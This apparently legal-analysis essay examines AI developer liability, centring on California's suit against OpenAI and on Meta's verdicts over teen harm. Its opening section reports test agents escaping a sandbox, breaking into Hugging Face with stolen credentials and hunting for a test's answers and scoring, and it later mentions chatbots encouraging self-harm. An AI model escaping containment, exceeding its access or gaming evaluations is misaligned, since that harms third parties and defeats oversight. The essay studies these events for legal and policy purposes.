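This case poses little risk to an AI developer that funds outside safety research and lets the researchers ask awkward questions. The risk is much greater for a developer that advertises independent testing but has its lawyers choose what the testers may examine. The soundness of the tests would be a weak defense, since much of the tobacco-funded science was sound too.

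### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is unusual because many of the disputed statements concern models that no customer had used.

Much of what happened in July is undisputed. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on these models escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers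 to a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

Bonta makes his main accusations in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes" they could not escape, but that it deliberately removed or left out safeguards during training and experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which Bonta treats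 as further evidence of poor monitoring. He further alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept experimenting after it had evidence that its containment was too weak.

The state also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

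No court has ruled on these issues. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, but California must still prove that the company's earlier assurances were misleading.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the legal claims in the complaint. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and acted unfairly by building highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. A third theory is that the agents' impersonation and use of stolen or falsified credentials were deceptive business practices by OpenAI. This theory is the least conventional of the three, because deception law usually concerns what a firm tells people, not how its software gains access to systems.

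The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a large number of people share. This claim fits the victims better than deception does, because Hugging Face was harmed when agents broke into its servers, whether or not anyone there had read OpenAI's statements about sandboxes. California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that, unlike those companies, it never promoted the activity that caused the harm.

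If California wins, the judge could order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and fix the nuisance, which might turn some of the company's voluntary safeguards into legal obligations. Bonta also wants restitution, profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents as the violations, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in penalties, but counting each misleading communication would make the total far larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties at only $1,250 per violation.

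### Where the deception claim is weak and strong

The breach of internal policies will help California on this claim only if OpenAI told outsiders about the policies or implied that it followed them, because people cannot be misled by a policy they have never heard of. In a negligence case, even a secret policy can be useful evidence of what the firm thought necessary.

The gap between 27 incidents and 80 would be damaging if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list. It might prove very little if OpenAI had called them examples, or if it used a broader definition of "incident" when it answered the investigators.

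OpenAI could also argue that people choose ChatGPT for its answers and have no interest in how the company contains its experiments. This may be true of someone who wants a recipe, but it is less convincing about a bank deciding whether to give an OpenAI agent access to its computers.

OpenAI also cannot count on courts to treat its safety reports as scientific or political speech exempt from consumer law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued over press releases and letters in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. An OpenAI post describing its own sandboxes looks fairly similar to Nike's letters, though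 a technical paper about AI agents in general would be harder to classify.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. His point about other labs has some support. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. That might help OpenAI in a negligence case, but it does much less to answer a charge of deception, because a false statement about monitoring is still false if competitors monitor just as badly.

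The parties also disagree about cooperation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, it will hurt OpenAI, whose defence relies heavily on its openness since July.

### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Bonta already had written safety commitments from OpenAI when he sued. The company had needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In October 2025, it signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Bonta said in the department's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

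The two states together obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the restructuring. The group thinks the most important one is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The agreement also required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico.

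These commitments are more like the Yahoo director's telephone promise than like advertising, because OpenAI made them to a named official who gave it something in return. Some are harder to enforce than others. An OpenAI director accused of putting growth first could reply that building AI quickly serves humanity, and it would be difficult to prove that the director didn't believe it. The committee's work is easier to check, because its minutes should show whether it reviewed the experimental models before the July tests or only models that were close to release.

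Vinyas lists no separate claim for breach of the memorandum, but the memorandum could still matter as evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly put growth ahead of safety, and the company had agreed in 2025 to put safety ahead of growth.

### The FTC and the other states

In October 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so its staff could compare the companies' public statements with their internal records. It has not accused either company of breaking the law, but it would need these records to do so.

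A company's first FTC case might not lead to a penalty, as Twitter's did not. But an FTC order could make every later safety statement much riskier, because each violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

States can seek penalties for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and its ten counts include deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of disregarding expert warnings and "falsely assuring users it was safe" while ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence. Florida also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

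Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Boone reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, with chatbots that give dangerous medical advice and encourage paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

"Safe" is vague, so OpenAI will probably call it puffery. The states' best answer is to point to the specific protections the company advertised alongside it, since a parent who has read about age checks and parental controls may reasonably take "safe for teenagers" more literally. The states can also bring these claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of families' private suits.

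The July attack has given the states another basis for challenging OpenAI. In August, 15 attorneys general told the company that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. Vinyas says most of the other state suits use such incidents to argue that OpenAI hid problems from ChatGPT's users, whereas California focuses on the people whose systems the agents attacked.

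### Do these cases teach firms to say less?

When a developer publishes details about its safeguards, an opponent can check them. If OpenAI had disclosed no incidents, California could not have compared the 27 it disclosed with the 80. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should have kept quiet, and this worries people who want developers to share what goes wrong.

After Nike lost in the California Supreme Court, it withheld its next corporate responsibility report and did not publish another until 2005. The ruling was still in force when Nike resumed, yet the new report named more than 700 factories that made its products. The threat of liability delayed Nike's disclosures but did not end them, and the new report was easier for outsiders to verify. However, one shoe company's response is weak evidence of how AI developers would behave.

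False assurances also do damage of their own, because people who believe them stop taking precautions. A parent might leave a 13-year-old alone with a chatbot because the company says it watches for signs of distress. False assurances also hurt careful competitors. If one developer pays for outside testing and another can simply claim to have done it, the first spends a lot of money without gaining any customers from it.

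The case for liability is much stronger than the objection when a statement describes present practice. A developer knows, or can find out, whether it monitors its training runs. It can also protect itself while still disclosing what it does. "Our software monitored 70 per cent of training runs in March" is not deceptive if it is true and the developer isn't hiding something important about the rest, and it is more useful to a customer than "we monitor our models". But deception law does nothing to make a developer publish the 70 per cent figure, and saying "we take monitoring seriously" carries even less legal risk.

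The objection is stronger for incident reports. A developer that discloses some of its failures tells the public more than one that discloses none, and if regulators punish it for leaving some out, developers may disclose fewer. Enforcers could limit this effect by suing only when a firm presented an incomplete list as complete or used it to reassure people.

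## Safety research and incident records as proof of knowledge

According to California, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company can give such a figure only if it keeps records, and most safeguards produce them. Testers write reports, monitoring software stores dated flags, and an engineer who finds a gap usually emails a colleague about it. In a lawsuit, these records show what the company knew, when it knew it, and which managers had heard about it.

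Suppose a developer's filter catches 92 per cent of messages about self-harm. On 3 March, a researcher reports to two vice-presidents that the filter misses most of these messages once a conversation has lasted two hours. In May, a user dies after a five-hour conversation. The filter is evidence that the developer tried to prevent such a death, but the report is evidence that two senior people knew the filter failed in long conversations. The jury will want to know what they did about the problem in the two months after the report.

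### What knowledge can prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred. An expert can testify to what the industry understood at the time, but an internal report of the risk makes foreseeability much easier to prove.

Knowledge also matters in failure-to-warn claims. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were known or knowable given the science at the time. If the company's own researchers had measured a risk, its lawyers will struggle to argue that the risk was too speculative to mention.

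Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which juries award on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. The usual standard is conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk, so proving that a company should have known of the risk is not enough. California also requires clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff generally has to connect the conduct to an officer, director or managing agent of the company, so the March report's distribution list could matter as much as its contents.

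A warning from outside the company can also prove knowledge. If a doctor emails the developer about a patient, the hearsay rule does not exclude the email when the patient's family offers it only to show that the developer received a warning, and not to prove that the doctor was right.

The family would still have to prove causation separately. Test records can also help the developer, because a reassuring result gave it a reason to think the risk was low.

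### Reading a system card from both sides

Both plaintiffs and defendants can use OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, as evidence. Suppose a man comes to treat GPT-4o as his only friend, stops taking his medication with its encouragement in 2025, and is hospitalized. He sues OpenAI for negligence and failure to warn.

OpenAI wrote in the card that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had probed the model. That testing helps OpenAI show that it took care. The man's lawyer will ask for the testers' reports to see what they found and how OpenAI responded.

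OpenAI also rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and as medium for persuasion. Those ratings would help OpenAI defend itself if somebody had used the model to attack a hospital, but they are much less useful against a claim about emotional dependence.

The man's best evidence is the passage on emotional reliance. OpenAI reported that some early users had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." The cases appeared benign to OpenAI, but it called for further investigation of longer-term effects. The passage makes it very hard for OpenAI to argue in 2025 that nobody could have foreseen emotional dependence. It also raises the question of what the further investigation found.

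The passage also helps OpenAI. A company that publishes a concern is not hiding it, and an honest judgment that the early cases were benign counts against conscious disregard. But the system card is a poor warning, because hardly any ChatGPT users read such documents.

Developers already use published test results as a defence. In its answer to the *Raine* lawsuit, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI argues that GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and cites its public safety scorecard. The plaintiffs also rely on OpenAI's records, in their case its monitoring records. A developer that uses this defence should expect a demand for all the material behind the score, including unpublished results.

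### The verdicts against Meta

In March 2026 two juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, within two days of each other.

The first case was a consumer protection suit that New Mexico's attorney general brought in 2023. On 24 March jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that jurors worked through a checklist of things the state accused Meta of knowing and not disclosing, including its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13, the amount of content about teenage suicide, and how its algorithms favoured harmful material. The jury set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total (*N.M. Jury Assesses Penalties Of $375M In Facebook Consumer Law Violation Suit*, Mealey's, 2026), which implies 75,000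 violations.

The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for negligence and failure to warn. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and blamed them for her depression and distorted body image. Her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll, partly to avoid Section 230. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was liable for 70 per cent of each, a total of $4.2 million.

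The Los Angeles jury saw an internal Meta document arguing that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Another memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Across the two trials, jurors also reviewed emails, presentations, survey results and research findings (Eberly, *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*). Meta's researchers had surveyed teenagers about harmful experiences on Instagram and studied how Facebook use affected emotional well-being.

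Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Los Angeles jury that young users' safety had always been a priority. He asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. That is a weak answer to a claim about compulsion, since compulsive users may keep returning to something that makes them miserable. In New Mexico, Meta's lawyers argued that the company disclosed risks and invested in safety, but accepted that some harmful material got through. Its executives acknowledged "problematic use" but not addiction.

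Meta's better argument in Los Angeles was about causation. Kaley's medical records indicated abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. But the jury had to decide whether her use of the platforms was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the sole cause.

Both verdicts may still change. The Los Angeles trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside, and Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google said it would appeal too. In New Mexico, after a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled on 6 August that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm, bringing the total to $942 million, according to Gil's *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).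 Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico judge also imposed safeguards, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he left infinite scroll and autoplay alone because Meta's competitors use them too. Industry custom is not a defence to negligence, but it still helped Meta considerably when the judge chose the remedy.

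Meta has settled many of the remaining claims. In August it agreed to pay $17 billion to end claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October it settled with both teenagers whose claims were next for trial in Los Angeles (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Olson's *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (2026) puts Meta's recent penalties at $42 billion. That total includes a $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October in a separate case about privacy and hate speech, so it is a poor measure of what the research on teenagers cost Meta.

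### Ramakrishnan's argument

Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, observes that Facebook hired social scientists partly to show that it took risks seriously, and that their work "can become a liability". An AI executive might conclude that the safest study is the one nobody runs. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks tort law encourages this conclusion. The argument has five premises:

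1. A developer that investigates a risk creates records that may help plaintiffs prove that its model caused harm and that it knew of the danger.
2. Proof of causation makes the developer more likely to pay, and proof of knowledge can add punitive damages. The developer can cite its research as evidence of care, but this may not make up for the extra exposure.
3. Regulators push the makers of cars and chemicals to test and disclose. AI developers face little pressure of this kind.
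4. AI developers are not much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products, so these incentives will affect what they do.
5. Society depends on the developers to discover the risks, because they hold most of the expertise and technology, and some of the worst risks are still poorly understood.

If all five are true, liability discourages the research society most needs. Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure would discourage some of it anyway, since bad findings also put off customers.

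Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, because a developer that must pay for any harm its model causes has even more reason to avoid evidence of causation. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which log every request, or publish it for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never find out which model was involved, let alone prove it. Publishing the model is thus riskier but leaves less evidence. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least hold the choice of release against the developer.

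### Is ignorance really safer?

Avoiding research into a product's dangers does not necessarily protect a company from liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its products as thoroughly as their dangers warrant. Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A manager's message saying "cancel the study, we don't want this in discovery" would be strong evidence of wilful blindness.

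Wilful blindness only partly addresses the problem because it requires a strong suspicion, which a company that never looks for risks may not have. If the plaintiff proves only a careless failure to test, the company will usually owe compensation but not punitive damages.

Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which was an obstacle for the patient in the hospital case. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks this requirement will defeat many negligence claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax it when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence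 caused it. If judges treat missing safety tests the same way, skipping them carries more legal risk than Ramakrishnan's argument about research suggests.

Developers also need tests to build a product that works. A company can't sell a coding agent without finding out how often it deletes the wrong files. Some of the worst evidence against Meta came from this kind of ordinary business research. The memo about 11-year-olds reported how well Instagram kept its users, a number Meta would have wanted even without any safety researchers. If Meta had closed its safety team, the memo would still have been in its files, and the company would have had less evidence that anyone there cared.

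Companies have a weaker commercial motive to study slow harm to users, especially when the harmful feature is popular. Suppose a study of long conversations might find a serious danger. If the developer could fix it for $5 million, it would want to know, because the repair would probably cost less than the lawsuits. If the only fix were to remove a feature that earns $300 million a year, the company would have to either give up the revenue or keep the feature with a record showing that it knew of the danger. Liability therefore discourages research most when a company expects that it won't want to act on the findings.

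The remaining reply is that the government can require the research. A developer can't avoid creating evidence by skipping a test the law requires. This is Ramakrishnan's own conclusion, and laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 have already made the third premise less true. But legislators can specify tests only for dangers they know about, and a developer that resents a test can run it badly.

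Ramakrishnan also suggests ways to make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit over a harm could owe damages beyond compensation if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose that harm. The same could apply if it had not hired competent, independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough without regulation, but the first addresses the problem directly because it removes much of what a developer saves by not investigating.

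There is little direct evidence of the effect's size, and nobody outside a company can count the studies it decided not to start. Eberly reports concern that technology companies have cut back on sensitive research, or restricted access to it, since Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's internal findings in 2021. Yet OpenAI has published detailed accounts of its monitoring since the Meta verdicts.

### Keeping records from claimants

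A company may try to keep its safety research confidential through attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with a lawyer but not the facts in them. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A plaintiff may not be able to obtain an engineer's memo to the legal department, but can still ask the engineer under oath what she saw.

A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate and write a report. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have needed a very similar one for business reasons anyway. A developer that sends its routine safety tests through the legal department is likely to have the same problem. If the developer tells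 the jury that its model passed those tests, it usually can't keep the unfavourable results privileged.

Some defendants have asked courts for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect a company's candid review of its own failings. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death, reasoning that doctors would not speak frankly if lawyers could read them. Few courts have extended the idea far. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews held before an accident, because companies have plenty of other reasons to hold them, including avoiding lawsuits. That reasoning applies fairly directly to a developer's pre-release tests and is also an answer to Ramakrishnan.

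Legislatures have gone further in medicine. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved outside organisation, and the analysis is then privileged in federal and state courts, with narrow exceptions. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or documents that the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. An injured patient can still learn what happened, but usually not what the hospital's reviewers concluded.

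Aviation has several narrower protections. Pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use the reports to punish them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A statute stops parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, although courts can admit investigators' factual findings. Courts have disagreed about whether to protect reports that airline employees file under their employers' safety programmes. A federal judge in Florida protected such reports in 1997, but one in Kentucky refused to in 2008.

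### Should AI incident reports get similar protection?

Congress could create a similar channel for AI developers. A company whose agent escaped from a test would send an account of the causes to a neutral body, which would warn other developers. Plaintiffs could not obtain the account or use it in court, so engineers could admit in it that they knew the sandbox was weak without giving plaintiffs evidence. Rival developers often use similar monitoring methods, so an early warning about a flaw in one company's system could prevent an accident at another.

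A privilege for frank safety analysis would hurt the people whom AI systems injure. Conversation logs might still show what a chatbot told a user, much as a medical record shows what drug a nurse gave. But the analysis is often the best proof that the company understood the danger, and without it a plaintiff may be unable to win punitive damages. New Mexico's case depended heavily on what Meta knew and did not disclose, and it would have been much harder to prove if the privilege had covered Meta's research on teenagers.

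The comparison with aviation also makes the developers' case look stronger than it is. A pilot who reports a mistake gets some protection against a regulator that could end her career, whereas a privilege would protect an AI company against the people it harmed. Aviation also has mandatory safety rules and an experienced public investigator, so the authorities can still find out why a plane crashed. AI has no established equivalent, and a privilege on its own could leave the public knowing less than it does now.

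A narrow privilege would still be worth trying. It should cover only analysis that a developer writes for the neutral body and files within days of an incident. Logs, test results, emails about release decisions and research into how products affect their users should remain available to plaintiffs. The developer should also lose the privilege if it reports a flaw and then leaves it unfixed without good reason, because a plaintiff injured later would need the report to prove that the company knew about the flaw.

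## Good faith: when safety programmes reduce punishment

Suppose the developer whose filter failed in long conversations had acted on its researcher's March report, and two engineers had tried a repair in April that didn't work. A jury could still decide that a reasonable developer would have cut long conversations short until it had a better repair, and make the company compensate the family. But the family would struggle to show that the company consciously disregarded the danger, so punitive damages would be less likely.

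A firm acts reasonably if it is careful enough, and in good faith if it honestly tries to be. The man with the hayrick in *Vaughan v. Menlove* was honest but still had to pay. Honest effort counts for more in decisions about punishment: whether a jury may add punitive damages, whether prosecutors charge a company, and how large a fine or penalty it pays. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, a judge setting a civil penalty can consider how wilful the misconduct was and how long it lasted. If OpenAI misled people about its sandboxes, its efforts to contain its agents might lower the penalty but would not excuse the statements.

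### Industry standards and punitive damages

In May 1987 Leonard Drabik was helping a friend build a storage shed when his head bumped the tip of the friend's nail gun, which drove a nail into his brain. The gun had a "contact trip", so it fired whenever its tip touched something while the user held the trigger down. A jury awarded $1.5 million in compensation and $7.5 million in punitive damages. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch, Inc* (1993), the Eighth Circuit threw out the punitive award and ordered a new trial on everything else.

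The manufacturer, Bostitch, had known about such accidents for years and had invented a safer mechanism, which fired only if the user pressed the tip down before pulling the trigger. In 1972 it made this mechanism standard on the model and stopped selling the contact trip. Customers liked the speed of the old version and began converting their new guns, often badly. Bostitch offered a kit for doing it properly, and was soon selling more kits than guns. In 1973 it brought back the contact trip over the objections of some of its engineers.

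This history helps a plaintiff prove a design defect, because Bostitch had a safer design and went back to selling the other one. The appeal court agreed that a jury could find the gun defective, but thought the same history weighed against punitive damages. Bostitch had changed the handle, patented a safer mechanism, kept it on sale and printed explicit warnings, and the contact trip was standard in the industry. Missouri law allowed punitive damages only for complete indifference to safety, and the court thought no reasonable jury could find that here. The engineers' objections did not change the result, because disagreement inside a company does not by itself justify punishing it.

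In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch, Inc* (1992), the trial judge gave the company's efforts less weight than the appeal court later did. The judge accepted that meeting industry standards and offering a safer option might have some value as evidence, but did not think they controlled the outcome. The main difference between the two courts was that the trial judge let the jury decide what the company's efforts showed about its state of mind, while the appeal court took that decision away from the jury.

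In Georgia, under *Stone Man v. Green* (1993), punitive damages are usually improper if the defendant followed the relevant regulations and industry standards. The law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Kentucky Supreme Court recognizes that compliance with safety regulations is generally inconsistent* (2015) gives the reasoning: a company that tries to follow rules meant to make a product safe cannot also be consciously disregarding safety.

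A federal judge in the Middle District of Georgia applied the Georgia rule in *Hernandez et al v. Crown Equipment Corporation* (2015). Jose Hernandez was driving a stand-up forklift in a warehouse when it hit the end of an aisle and crushed his left foot. Surgeons had to amputate his lower leg. He argued that the forklift should have had a door. The judge sent the design claim to trial but dismissed the claim for punitive damages.

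Crown's accident records included 741 earlier injuries to drivers' left legs and feet in similar collisions, and 782 accidents in which a forklift tipped over or fell off a loading dock. The tip-overs and falls had killed at least 19 people, compared with one death from a leg or foot injury. Crown's engineers and outside consultants had studied doors and concluded that a door could slow a driver's escape. No manufacturer in the world fitted one as standard, and the body that writes the American safety standard had twice rejected requiring one.

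The studies were probably Crown's best evidence. Without them, Crown would have had records of 741 injuries and no explanation for keeping the design. Ramakrishnan is right that safety research can prove what a company knew, but here it also proved that Crown had thought about the problem. An AI developer should consider both effects when deciding whether to commission a study.

The judge contrasted Crown with two companies that had met the applicable standards and still faced punitive damages. There was evidence that General Motors had rejected safer fuel tanks for its pickup trucks for economic reasons. Cooper Tire had allegedly refused cheap repairs to protect its profit margin, although its competitors had adopted safer designs. A developer that leaves out a filter because it blocks too many nurses' questions resembles Crown, while one that leaves it out because it reduces the time users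 spend in the app is more like General Motors.

Hurwitz and Lu conclude that courts generally reject punitive damages when a defendant complied with standards. They cite only three cases, including *Drabik* and *Hernandez*, so "generally" may be too strong. In *Benavides*, a Florida jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla even though, according to the Chamber of Commerce, the missing safeguards were not customary. Compliance is also a weak defence if the firm knows that the standard is inadequate.

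In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld $1 million in punitive damages over a fabric that had passed the federal flammability test, holding that compliance was relevant but did not rule out punishment. In 1969 four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc had reached across an electric stove to turn off a timer. Her cotton pyjamas caught fire at once, leaving permanent scars over a fifth of her body. In 1956 an official had written, "We are always sitting on somewhat of a powder keg." The textile industry had originally devised the test, and newspaper passed it by a margin of 48 per cent. The head of research at Riegel, the fabric's maker, knew this and had told another, more senior official.

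The same problem can arise with AI benchmarks. Suppose the developer in the March example had passed an industry self-harm test that used only single messages. It could normally cite the result as evidence of good faith. But once its own researcher had reported that the filter failed after two hours of conversation, the company would know, much as Riegel did, that the test missed the danger.

States also differ in how much they defer to official standards. According to the defence law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2005), many treat government requirements as minimums that a jury may accept or reject, while some do not allow punitive damages over a drug or device that the Food and Drug Administration approved and the maker sold lawfully. A developer's own framework has no such approval, so the developer would have to show from the facts of the case that it deserves credit.

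### Credit for anti-harassment policies

Employment law has the longest record of giving firms credit for safeguards they adopted voluntarily. Federal discrimination statutes do not explicitly require employers to have a written policy or complaints procedure, but most large employers have both.

In June 1998, the Supreme Court decided two cases about supervisors who had sexually harassed employees. It held that an employer is responsible for a supervisor's harassment. But if the supervisor took no formal action against the employee, such as firing or demotion, the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided.

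Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, had sued the city of Boca Raton, Florida. The Court held that the city could not use the defence because it had never distributed its policy against harassment to the beach staff, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when they complained. Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman at Burlington Industries, knew about her company's policy but had not reported the vice-president who harassed her. The Court gave Burlington a chance to prove the defence.

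*Faragher* and *Ellerth* set a test of reasonableness, which a sincere but useless effort should fail. An employer that passes owes the employee nothing. *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999) concerns good faith and affects only punitive damages. Carole Kolstad said the association had denied her a promotion because she was a woman. The Court held that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if the manager acted contrary to the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law. Justice O'Connor worried that a harsher rule would discourage employers from teaching managers about discrimination, since managers who know the law are more easily found reckless when they break it.

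A written policy is not always enough to show good faith under *Kolstad*. Later in 1999, in *EEOC v. Wal-Mart Stores*, the Tenth Circuit upheld punitive damages for a worker with a hearing impairment. Wal-Mart had a general policy of treating people equally, but it had not shown that it taught its supervisors what disability law required.

### A study of 1,024 court opinions

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They argued that judges had gradually come to share employers' idea of compliance. Employers adopt policies and complaints procedures to show respect for the law. As these become familiar, lawyers and judges begin to treat having them as equivalent to obeying the law.

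*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, gives more detail on the method. The researchers had searched Westlaw, found about 51,000 opinions and taken every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each sampled opinion and coded how the judge had treated 45 types of "structure", such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal performance reviews.

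The students recorded deference if a judge, without asking whether a structure was adequate, took it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. They also recorded deference if the judge called a structure adequate despite plain evidence to the contrary, or admitted that it was inadequate and credited it anyway. Even a minimal examination counted as scrutiny.

In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the Sixth Circuit held it against a dismissed employee that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) was decided just after the period of the study. The employer had told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in Leopold's case was the alleged harasser, and its policy gave no assurance against retaliation. The judge acknowledged the problem with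 the reporting rule but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". An appeal court affirmed the decision in 2001.

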